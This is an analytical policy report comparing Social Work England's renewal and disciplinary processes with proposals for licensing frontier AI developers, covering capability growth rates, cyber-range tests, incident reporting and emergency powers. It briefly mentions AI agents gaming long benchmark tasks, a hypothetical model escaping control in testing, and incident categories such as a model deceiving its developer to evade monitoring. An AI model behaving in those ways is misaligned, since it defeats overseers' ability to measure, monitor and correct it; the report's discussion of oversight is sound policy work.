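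Before consulting, Social Work England ran an anonymous survey of social workers, which closed on 4 December 2026. Fitness to Practise News' *Social Work England launches survey to shape future CPD requirements* (2026) reported that the questions covered how often people should submit evidence, what effect learning should have and how to strengthen public confidence in it. Social Work England also sought views on involving people outside the regulator in the checks, according to its *Have your say on our future approach to continuing professional development (CPD)* (2026).

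The 2026 renewal window closed on 30 November under the old rules, which required two pieces of learning and one peer discussion. The regulator plans to check up to 3 per cent of the records, or roughly 3,000 people, in the first new sample since the 2023 round. This will restore some of the deterrent. If a three-year cycle then began for everyone in December 2027, nobody would complete it until late 2030, eleven years after Social Work England opened.

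## How often a frontier AI licence would need review

A social worker's qualification, legal duties and most of her skills usually stay the same from one year to the next, so a yearly declaration keeps the register reasonably accurate. An AI company may replace its best model several times in a year, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked. How often a regulator would need to review a licence depends on how fast the technology improves, which researchers have measured, at least roughly.

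### Growth between checks

If an ability doubles every d months and a regulator checks it every T months, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between checks. With a doubling time of six months and annual checks, it grows fourfold between checks.

The best-known estimate of d comes from METR, a US research organisation that tests AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR gives an agent more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks. It then estimates the agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the agent is expected to complete half the time.

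METR originally estimated, in March 2025, that this horizon doubled about every seven months. It now estimates a doubling time of about 129 days for the period since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Time between checks | Growth if the horizon doubles every 129 days | Growth across METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
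| 24 months | 51 times | 25 to 130 times |
| 12 months | 7.1 times | 5.0 to 11.4 times |
| 6 months | 2.7 times | 2.2 to 3.4 times |
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Suppose a company's agents could complete two-hour tasks half the time when it received a two-year licence. By renewal, they would complete tasks of about a hundred hours half the time. A regulator would have to return about every four months to review each company before this task length doubled. These figures are very sensitive to the doubling time, and at METR's old estimate of seven months, the task length would grow only elevenfold over two years.

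Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to task length. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR has found that agents do worse when the work is messier. Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. Those long tasks matter most for the newest models, so cheating may make growth look somewhat faster than it is. But even the slow end of METR's range gives 25-fold growth in two years.

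The regulator may also be unable to measure the growth. Most tasks behind METR's original estimate took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR has since added longer tasks, but it warns that measurements above 16 hours are still unreliable. Its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which it measured that February, is about 12 hours. At the estimated rate, the best models would pass 16 hours less than two months later, so for most of a two-year licence they would be beyond what the test can reliably measure. Each evaluation also takes METR at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 it had no figures for several recent models.

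The rate of AI progress can change before a regulator has finished writing its rules. In November 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* A regulator planning yearly checks would have expected task length to grow a little under threefold between checks using the November estimate, and nearly sixfold using the February one.

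### A two-year licence granted in January 2026

Suppose a regulator had granted OpenAI a two-year licence on 1 January 2026, after checking that its security and safeguards were good enough for the models of the time. That April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. On 1 December, when the licence would still have had 13 months to run, the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten its hardest network, Zero Energy.

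The institute built Zero Energy with a security firm, followed many of the usual defensive practices and did not deliberately leave a way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

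The conditions favoured the models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The test is therefore weak evidence about attacks on a well-defended company, but much better evidence for licensing decisions, because a regulator needs to know what a model could do if its safeguards failed or somebody stole it.

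The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The range had taken five months to build, which is longer than one doubling on METR's estimate, and these models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it.

Shorter fixed intervals would have helped less than the table of growth suggests. With quarterly reviews, the regulator would have visited on 1 October 2026 and again on 1 January 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about six weeks from either visit. The formula is based on smooth growth, but a company's abilities jump when it finishes a new model. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests models' hacking skills, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. Success on the easy challenges rose from 14 to 63 per cent, and on the hard ones from 17 to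 39 per cent, though neither model solved any in the top category. A review of each new model before release would have caught that change whatever the date.

A long licence would also lose some of its purpose before it expired. In 2025, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by six to ten months in the AI Security Institute's internal evaluations. The Institute later measured smaller gaps, but cautioned that these might not hold for the most recent jumps in ability. If the lag held, by the end of 2026 people without a licence could download models roughly as capable as those OpenAI had needed a licence for in January.

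### Review intervals in AI law

No law yet requires frontier developers to renew a true licence, but several require periodic filings, reports or reviews. New York's register of large developers is the closest to professional renewal. Section 1428, as published by the New York State Senate, requires renewal every two years, or earlier if a frontier model changes owner or the filed information changes materially. The filed statement contains only corporate details, so a company would have to renew if a new investor bought 5 per cent of it, but not if it released a model that could break into hardened networks. DIGIT has the power to ask for more information. If it required a list of each company's frontier models, every new model would arguably be a material change.

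New York's other duties are more frequent. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least yearly. Every three months, or on another schedule agreed with DIGIT, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The duty is to summarise "any" assessment, so what DIGIT learns depends on how often the developer carries one out. California requires the same framework and yearly review, according to Morrison Foerster, but has no register.

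Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, agree to assess their safety frameworks at least once a year. They also agree to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed. An update is due sooner if the company has reason to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds.

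In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They turned its provisions on frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced in the House with four colleagues on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

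| Law or proposal | Fixed intervals | Events that require action sooner |
|---|---|---|
| New York, register | Renewal every two years | Transfer of a model's ownership; material change to the filed information |
| New York, other duties | Yearly framework review; summaries of internal risk every three months | New or substantially modified model; safety incident (72 hours) |
| California | Yearly framework review | New or substantially modified model; safety incident (15 days) |
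| EU code of practice | Yearly framework assessment; six-monthly reports on the most capable models | Company has reason to doubt its case for a model's safety |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yearly framework review; independent audit every six months | New or substantially modified model; safety incident (15 days); audit ordered by the regulator |
| FRONTIER Act bill | Yearly registration and audit; summaries of internal risk every three months; assessor's report on the largest developers at least every six months | New or substantially modified model; safety incident (72 hours); assessor finds that an earlier conclusion no longer holds (7 days) |

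The two-year interval is much longer than METR's estimated doubling time of 129 days, but it applies to the information that changes most slowly, such as ownership and office addresses. The evidence from England suggests that periodic renewal is good at keeping a list accurate, and a filing every year or two is enough for that. A British bank's permission to operate has no expiry date because supervisors monitor the bank continuously. A frontier AI licence could likewise run for years, provided the regulator checked the models much more often than it renewed the licence.

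### Audits every six months

The Great American AI Act draft would give most of this checking to independent auditors. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire an independent verification organisation within a year of the law's enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate for the risk. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the draft with state laws, auditors would have access to unredacted material, though the developer could impose reasonable security rules.

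Checking adequacy is an important step beyond New York's law. The draft is also unusual because it would require licences for auditors but not developers. The government could revoke an auditor's licence for obsolete methods, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. This rule is sensible because a test that no model has beaten can become useless within a day.

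The FRONTIER Act kept the six-month maximum but applied it to fewer companies. Only "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an assessor to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. Smaller frontier developers above a lower limit would have a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks. A company that spent $9 billion on AI in three years would not need the adequacy assessment, however capable its models were. The bill also restored a federal version of New York's register, which the June draft had left out, and made renewal yearly.

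King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, praised the bill for licensing assessors to exercise judgement instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. His argument fits the evidence on pace, since Congress could hardly rewrite a statute every four months. OpenAI also backed the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. This suggests OpenAI thinks the burden is bearable.

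Germer (2026) argued in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that periodic audits are not enough. He called the bill a meaningful step but said oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. He has a point about records. An assessor who arrives in July to ask why a company released a model in February needs to see what the managers knew in February, and an explanation written in July is a poor substitute. England's social work regulator had the same worry about learning records written months after the event.

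The bill's coverage could also become outdated. Officials would have to review its thresholds for computing, revenue and spending at least every two years, but could only raise them. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials could not lower the computing threshold to cover it.

### Who decides that a change matters

An event-triggered review takes place when something specified happens, such as a new model or a safety incident, instead of on a fixed date. It suits AI better than a fixed schedule because the regulator does its work when AI abilities jump. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide whether the event has happened.

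A completely new model is easy to recognise, but deciding when a modified model counts as new is harder. New York's and California's laws require each large developer's framework to explain how the developer itself decides when a model has changed enough to require a new public report. The developer therefore makes the first judgement, using a test it has written, even though a new report would mean extra work for it and perhaps a delayed release.

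The federal proposals would give the government more say over what counts as a "substantial" change. The June draft would allow the Secretary of Commerce to set the criteria, and the FRONTIER Act would require a Commerce Department official to set them within 180 days of enactment. Developers would still be the first to apply the criteria to their own models.

Both texts also rely on a weak definition of a substantial modification. They define it as a significant change in how a model is "deployed", such as a new feature or the release of its weights (its parameters), that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. This is partly circular, since a company has to know whether a change needs an assessment to decide whether to do one. The definition also emphasises how people access the model more than what the model can do. Because deploying means making the model available to outsiders,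 an improvement that a company kept for its own staff would not count, although the company would be expected to mention it in the next quarterly summary.

A company could also get round the rule by making many small updates. If each of ten updates improved a model's performance on some dangerous task by 10 per cent, the total improvement would be about 160 per cent, yet the company could plausibly call each update minor. The official writing the criteria could prevent this by comparing every update with the last version an assessor reviewed, instead of with the version before it.

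For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act also has a trigger outside the developer's control. An assessor who concludes that new information, unexpected abilities or a material change has invalidated an earlier finding must report this to the government and the developer within seven days. The developer then has seven days to tell the assessor what it will do, and the assessor has seven more to judge whether that is adequate. The government must have the developer's response and the assessor's opinion within 21 days of the developer receiving the report. The procedure could therefore take 28 days, during which METR's measure would grow by about 16 per cent. That is fast enough for most purposes, and the next section covers risks that need a faster response.

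The seven days start only when the assessor reaches a conclusion, however, and the bill sets no deadline for that. The company also pays the assessor, which would have to admit that its earlier report was no longer correct. The bill bars payment that depends on the result of the yearly audit, and an assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. These incentives help, but a nervous assessor might still wait for the next six-monthly report. The government could order an extra assessment at any time, but it would first need a reason to suspect that something had changed.

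Definitions matter for safety incidents as well, though these seem more clear-cut. In New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, as Davis Polk explains. If someone stole the weights of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, the company might have nothing to report until a person was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself, which is clearly the better rule for a regulator deciding whether a company's security is still good enough for a licence.

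A regulator could rely less on the company's judgement by choosing review triggers that outsiders can check. It could require a review before each new model's release, after a set amount of extra training, or when a model passes an official test such as Zero Energy. None of these triggers would be enough alone, because tests become less useful over time and extra computing is an imperfect guide to ability. But a company would find it hard to argue that a model had not changed materially if it had just passed a test that its predecessor never could.

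### Training hours for AI staff

If an AI regulator borrowed Northern Ireland's social work rule, safety engineers would need 90 hours of learning every three years. If METR's trend continued, the time horizon would grow about 360-fold over that period. An engineer could finish her hours in the first six months, perhaps with a course on the hacking abilities of current models, and still meet the requirement while working with systems the course had not anticipated. An engineer who learned in April 2026 that models could beat small, weakly defended networks would have been out of date by December.

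Shorter, more frequent sessions would help a little. Thirty hours a year could be two and a half hours a month, with teachers using the latest test results. But frontier companies employ many of the people who produce those results, who probably learn more from their daily work than from an approved course, so compulsory technical hours would add little for them.

The best defence of training is that much of what staff need to know changes more slowly than the models do. An engineer should know who can stop a training run, what counts as an incident, whom to call at night and what to do if a manager tells her to keep quiet. Those lessons would have been useful in 2023 and will probably still be useful in 2030. They also concern specific behaviour, of the kind that education meetings modestly improved in the trials on health professionals.

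Legal duties do change somewhat. California gives a developer 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and New York gives it 72 hours, while both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft of the federal law proposed 15 days for ordinary incidents, and the July bill cut that to 72 hours. A course would need frequent revision if it taught staff to memorise deadlines, but rarely if it taught them to report a suspected incident internally the same day, which would meet all of these rules.

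Practice exercises would probably be more useful than required hours of training. A company could simulate the theft of a model's weights on a Friday evening, without warning most of the staff, and see whether a proper report was ready for the regulator within 72 hours. Unlike England's social work learning records, the exercise would test what people did, and the company could repeat it with each new model.

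Training can also encourage a safety culture, meaning a workplace where people raise problems early and managers listen, but only if speaking up is reasonably safe. New York's Act, as Davis Polk notes, does not protect whistleblowers, though California's does. Under the June draft, workers who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation of federal AI law would have been entitled to reinstatement and double back pay. Without that kind of protection, an engineer might know when to raise an alarm and still stay silent for fear of retaliation.

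## Investigating failures and withdrawing permission

Anyone in England with a concern about a social worker can report it to Social Work England, which decides through its fitness to practise process whether to restrict or suspend the social worker or remove them from the register. In her review for the Department for Education, Dame Annie Hudson called this function the "litmus test" of a professional regulator. She had no concerns about the quality of the decisions, but they take years.

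### From complaint to sanction

A mother might complain that a social worker recorded a visit to her child that never took place. At triage, the regulator's staff check that the social worker is registered and that the complaint concerns something that could legally make her unfit to practise. They then decide whether there are reasonable grounds to investigate, considering how serious the matter is, what evidence is likely to exist, whether it has happened before and what the employer has already done. They must investigate if they are in doubt.

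Investigators collect the case file, seek evidence from the social worker and her employer, and let her comment on the material. Two case examiners, one a practising social worker and the other a lay person, then decide whether a panel could realistically find her unfit to practise. If not, they usually close the case, sometimes with advice or a warning. If so, they may offer an "accepted disposal", in which she admits the main facts and that her fitness to practise is impaired, and agrees to a sanction. The case goes to a hearing if she refuses or the public interest requires one.

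A panel of two or three independent adjudicators hears the case, usually in public and online. The panel decides what happened, whether it gives legal grounds for action, whether the social worker is currently unfit to practise, and what to do. A social worker who made a bad mistake four years ago and has since put it right may therefore keep her registration without restrictions. Otherwise, the panel can give her a warning, set conditions on her work, suspend her or remove her from the register. It publishes its reasons on her register entry.

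The social worker can appeal, and so can the Professional Standards Authority if it thinks the panel has not protected the public. The authority has brought 11 appeals since 2019. Four succeeded, six ended in settlements and it withdrew one.

Suspended social workers often return to practice. Since 2019, 430 suspensions and sets of conditions have ended, and 259 of those social workers returned to unrestricted practice. Most of the other 171 had stopped engaging with the regulator or asked to leave the register.

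If the risk seems too great to wait for a hearing, adjudicators can impose an interim order, which restricts the social worker while enquiries continue. They might do this if the police have charged her with a crime. Adjudicators must review the order every six months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

### Years of waiting

| Stage | Who handles it | What they decide | Typical time, 2025 to 2026 |
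|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Regulator's staff | Whether there are reasonable grounds to investigate | 31 weeks |
| Investigation | Regulator's investigators | They gather evidence for the case examiners | 55 weeks |
| Case examination | One social worker and one lay person | Whether a panel could realistically find the person unfit | Recently above the 12-week target |
| Hearing | Two or three adjudicators | Facts, current fitness and sanction | 168 weeks |

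Social Work England's cases that ended in a hearing in 2025 to 2026 had taken a median of four and a half years, the longest median of any UK health and care regulator. About a quarter of the cases awaiting a hearing in March 2026 were between four and five years old. Four were more than eight years old, so they began before Social Work England existed.

The Professional Standards Authority found that the regulator failed its timeliness standard in 2021-22 and in each of the next three years, and it wrote to ministers about the delays in March 2025 and March 2026. Seven of the ten regulators the Authority oversees currently fail the same standard. Delay is therefore a common weakness of professional discipline, and an AI regulator that copied the process would probably be slow too.

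Some of the causes were outside Social Work England's control. It inherited 1,459 open cases, and complaints rose to 251 a month in early 2026, against a forecast of about 154. Between 40 and 50 per cent of cases involve legally restricted information, mostly from the family courts, and a complainant can withdraw consent to share it partway through. But Hudson also found that early investigations had been too light, that staff turnover had caused long delays, and that the regulator had been slow to carry out its own reforms. One manager described having less than seven days to answer a request and then hearing nothing for months.

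The regulator closes 84 per cent of cases at triage. This is good for social workers who have done nothing seriously wrong, although they may wait seven months for the decision. The regulator closes about 97 per cent of complaints from the public at triage, compared with 42 per cent of those from employers. Many of the public's complaints may only be about decisions the complainant disliked. But most of the 82 members of the public who told Hudson about their experience had little or no confidence in the process, and one pointed out that complainants had often "just gone through the most distressing event of their life".

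Accepted disposals are the regulator's best way of reducing delay so far, shortening a case by an average of two years and nine months. The 255 agreed between April 2021 and March 2024 saved an estimated £9.7 million, or about £38,000 each. However, the Professional Standards Authority cannot challenge them, and Hudson wants it to have that power. An AI regulator would need such an outside check even more, because it would be negotiating with companies that have far more money and better lawyers than any social worker.

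The process also affects some groups more than others. Social Work England reported in March 2024 that men made up 16 per cent of the register, 22 per cent of referrals and 33 per cent of cases reaching a hearing. For Black social workers the figures were 17, 19 and 24 per cent, and for people aged 40 or over they were roughly 64, 65 and 77 per cent. These percentages don't show how much of the difference is due to bias and how much to other causes, such as the work people do. But the gaps widen as cases progress, so biased complaints cannot be the whole explanation. The regulator has published principles for fair referral and plans anti-racism training for the staff and partners involved.

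In its July 2026 response, the Department for Education told Social Work England to produce an improvement plan within six months (by January 2027), with outside support, clear milestones and new forecasts. Ministers threatened to use their legal powers over the regulator if it missed the deadline or made too little progress afterwards. There are some signs of improvement, including a 59 per cent rise in triage decisions in 2025 to 2026, but the regulator does not expect the hearings backlog to reach a manageable level until 2030 to 2031.

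### Individual blame for an employer's failures

The sanctions all apply to individuals. A panel can suspend a social worker who missed the signs of abuse in one of her thirty cases, but it can't make the council hire more staff. If her manager is also a registered social worker, somebody could complain about him too. The regulator has no power over the councillors who set the budget.

Employers have a good deal of influence over which social workers get into trouble. More than half of employers' referrals pass triage, while almost none from the public do, and employers hold much of the evidence. An employer can therefore present a staff shortage as one employee's incompetence, then take months to supply the records that would show otherwise. Hudson did not accuse employers of doing this deliberately, but she wanted them to cooperate better with investigations. The Department for Education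 agreed in its response that employers' responsibilities should be clearer, but had not yet decided how to clarify them.

The reply is that the public still needs protection from individual social workers. They can help to separate children from their parents, and a dishonest one can resign from one council and apply to another. Better staffing would not have stopped her from lying, and a finding on the register warns her next employer. The process can also take bad working conditions into account, since a panel that asks whether a social worker is fit to practise now can conclude that she would do the job well with a reasonable caseload.

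This argument is persuasive for dishonesty, cruelty and lasting incompetence. It is much less persuasive for mistakes that almost anyone with thirty cases would have made, because removing one overworked social worker leaves her cases to colleagues who are just as busy. It is also little comfort to a social worker who clears her name after four and a half years.

A company licence for AI would avoid this problem. If a company rushed its safety tests, the regulator could suspend its permission to release models without having to find one tester to blame.

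### Reporting incidents within 72 hours

New York will soon require AI developers to report incidents within 72 hours. These reports are the nearest AI equivalent to a complaint about a social worker, except that the company reports its own incidents. Self-reporting makes sense because outsiders often cannot see what happened. If a model escaped its developer's control during a test, perhaps only a few employees would know.

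The federal FRONTIER Act has the same limit. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, it runs from when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company could not wait for its own investigation to finish. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that only one of the four kinds of incident requires actual harm. The other three are stealing or tampering with a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

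The bill would also let members of the public report incidents confidentially. Officials would have to review every report from a developer but could choose whether to review those from the public. Social Work England's experience of public complaints makes this discretion understandable. But it would presumably also apply to a report from an engineer about her own employer, even though she might be the government's best source.

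Three days is a reasonable time to find out about an incident, but the RAISE Act would then give New York no power to suspend the company. England has strong powers but uses them slowly. If METR's estimate of a 129-day doubling time held, the length of task that AI agents can complete would double more than twelve times during a median English case that went to a hearing.

### Federal control over releases in 2026

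In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, which prompted the Trump administration to act. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to certain frontier models before release. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), the order cut the access period from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30 and expressly rejected any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

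Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Export controls ordinarily restrict the supply of technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. But here the public lost access to both models, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article by the Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank.

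OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead offered the model only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with officials to reach general release as soon as possible. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

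The order also called for a voluntary framework for frontier models. In early August the White House invited companies to review it (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026) but did not publish it.

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a further voluntary agreement with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this to mean that the United States would continue to rely on self-regulation. On 3 December, the administration and the companies set deadlines for four of the agreement's goals. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the deadlines for control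 standards and board reviews follow in January. The agreement is still nonbinding, as Semafor noted in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

### Whether this is licensing

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps together add up to a licensing system, though none would alone. The administration decides what standards a model must meet, who may use it early and when the developer may release it to the public. No statute explicitly gives it these powers. OpenAI agreed to the government's request, but only after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so the think tank calls the system voluntary "in name only".

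It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been justified, and that another administration might have done the same. Its concern is secret decisions by a government that has punished its critics. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over the department's attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. A president could also give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party, or hold back a model that competed with one his family had invested in. These last two examples are hypothetical, but without published rules, outsiders would struggle to tell whether something similar had happened.

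The administration says cooperation is voluntary, and the wording of its order supports this. The think tank names no law that OpenAI would have broken by launching GPT-5.6 anyway, whereas a company that needs a licence breaks the law if it operates without one. The government had shown only that it could restrict a model after release.

For a company deciding whether to launch, however, the difference is small. If officials can withdraw a model within days, a sensible company will ask them first, and their informal approval then works much like a licence. The think tank is therefore right about the practical effect. The arrangement may even be worse for companies than a formal licence, which would at least include a deadline for the decision and a way to challenge a refusal.

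### The Senate draft and the House bills

Some members of Congress want to put these powers into law. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the existing federal arrangements "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

Republican US senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a bill with their Democratic colleague Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) first reported its terms in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, based partly on two Senate aides. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The Commerce Secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

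The government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not decided how far this power should go or who would run the safety tests, and had not published the bill's text. The draft would also override state AI laws, probably including New York's.

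Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The FRONTIER Act would allow civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking its transparency rules, and $10,000 a day for failing to register, ten times New York's rate. The attorney general could ask a court to order a company to comply. The bill's ordinary procedure for a new risk can take 28 days. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a danger can't wait that long, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

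These orders are for an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also help with a weapon, act criminally without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. A high threshold is sensible for a power this strong. But it might not cover a company that guarded its models badly when no attack was yet expected, and suspension could be the right response there too.

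Trahan has since revised the July bill, without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original with her. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted it on 4 December as one of three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The stalled Senate draft was not on the list.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three that would create a full licensing system, with approval required before each release. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary stop a release. Its emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long. Any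 bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

### Fair process for an AI company

A social worker facing suspension can read the standards she is accused of breaking, answer the evidence and argue her case before people who did not investigate her. She receives written reasons and can appeal. Anthropic and OpenAI had much less to rely on in June 2026. The administration did not complete the framework until August, and then kept it from the public. A new company that the White House had not invited to review the framework would have no sure way of knowing what the government expected.

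Some secrecy can be justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals do the same. But a government can publish the standard a model must meet and keep the test itself confidential. The FRONTIER Act already lets companies leave sensitive details out of their reports if they explain the omission and give the government the full version. A government could likewise publish its reasons for blocking a model, leaving out sensitive details and explaining the omission.

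The bill also has a fair rule for the private assessors it would license. If a model that an assessor verified turns out to be inadequately protected, the assessor can keep its licence by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. The rules for suspending a developer should be at least this clear.

The hardest part is deciding how quickly to act. A full hearing before any action would leave a dangerous model in use for months, while a suspension without a hearing could do great damage if the government was wrong. When a council suspends a social worker, her colleagues can take over her cases. But if an order stopped all of Anthropic's sales for a week, the company would lose about $1.3 billion at its third-quarter rate, and its customers could lose tools they used every day.

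England's interim orders suggest a sensible compromise, in which a regulator could restrict a model immediately but would have to persuade an independent panel within days to let the restriction continue. Six months between reviews, as in social work, would be much too long for AI. A six-month appeal would not help much either, because competitors would probably have released something better by then, and the company could lose its market even if it won. The Senate draft's right to go to federal court is valuable only if the court can decide quickly.

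In England, the Professional Standards Authority can also appeal when a panel has been too lenient. The reported Senate terms let companies challenge a block, but mention no way for anyone else to challenge a decision to allow a dangerous model. Officials under pressure from a rich company and its customers may be more likely to make that mistake.

### Models that cannot be recalled

The government could take Mythos and Fable away from the public because the models ran on computers that Anthropic controlled or could cut off. Customers used the models over the internet and never had their own copies, so they could no longer use them when Anthropic stopped providing access.

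An open-weight model is different because users download the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Someone with enough computing power can then run it without contacting the developer, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. If a regulator later suspended the developer's licence, the copies already downloaded would still work.

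Suspending a social worker is effective because she is one person, employers can look her up on the register, and most will not let her practise while she is suspended. But users of a downloaded model do not have to check a register, and thousands of people may have identical copies in countries where the regulator has no authority.

A government could still order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them. This would prevent most law-abiding businesses from using the model, which could be worthwhile if the danger came from careless use. It would do little to stop a criminal group with its own hardware. Stealing a closed model's weights has much the same effect as publishing them, so a report within 72 hours may arrive after the thieves have made copies.

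Supporters of open models can reasonably see this permanence as an advantage. If a president blocked models to punish his opponents, people who had already downloaded one could keep using it. But people who had downloaded a dangerous model could also keep using it after a justified ban.

Any decisive check on an open-weight model has to happen before its release. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer releasing a new model's weights would have to publish a report on the model, but could publish both at the same time. An official who found a serious danger by reading the report would be too late to stop the release.

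## Whether licensing improves quality and what it costs

Licensing can protect the public by keeping out people who would do bad work, but it can also keep out people who would do good work and allow licence holders to charge more. Economists usually try to measure these effects by comparing places with different rules for the same job. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where each state decides which occupations to license.

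### Studies of licensed occupations

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) used survey data on occupations that only some states license, such as dental assisting, which requires a licence in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. It estimated that licensing everyone in an occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but cuts the number of people working in it by 29 per cent.

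The study assessed whether licensing is worthwhile by looking at how workers and customers respond to it. If higher wages fully made up for the extra training, people would not avoid the occupation. If customers valued the training at more than it added to the price, they would spend more on the service in total. By this reasoning, licensing destroyed about 12 per cent of the value that workers and customers got from the occupation. Workers bore 70 per cent of the loss, because higher wages covered only about 60 per cent of what the training cost them. Customers seemed to think the service had improved, but they valued the improvement at only about 80 per cent of the price increase.

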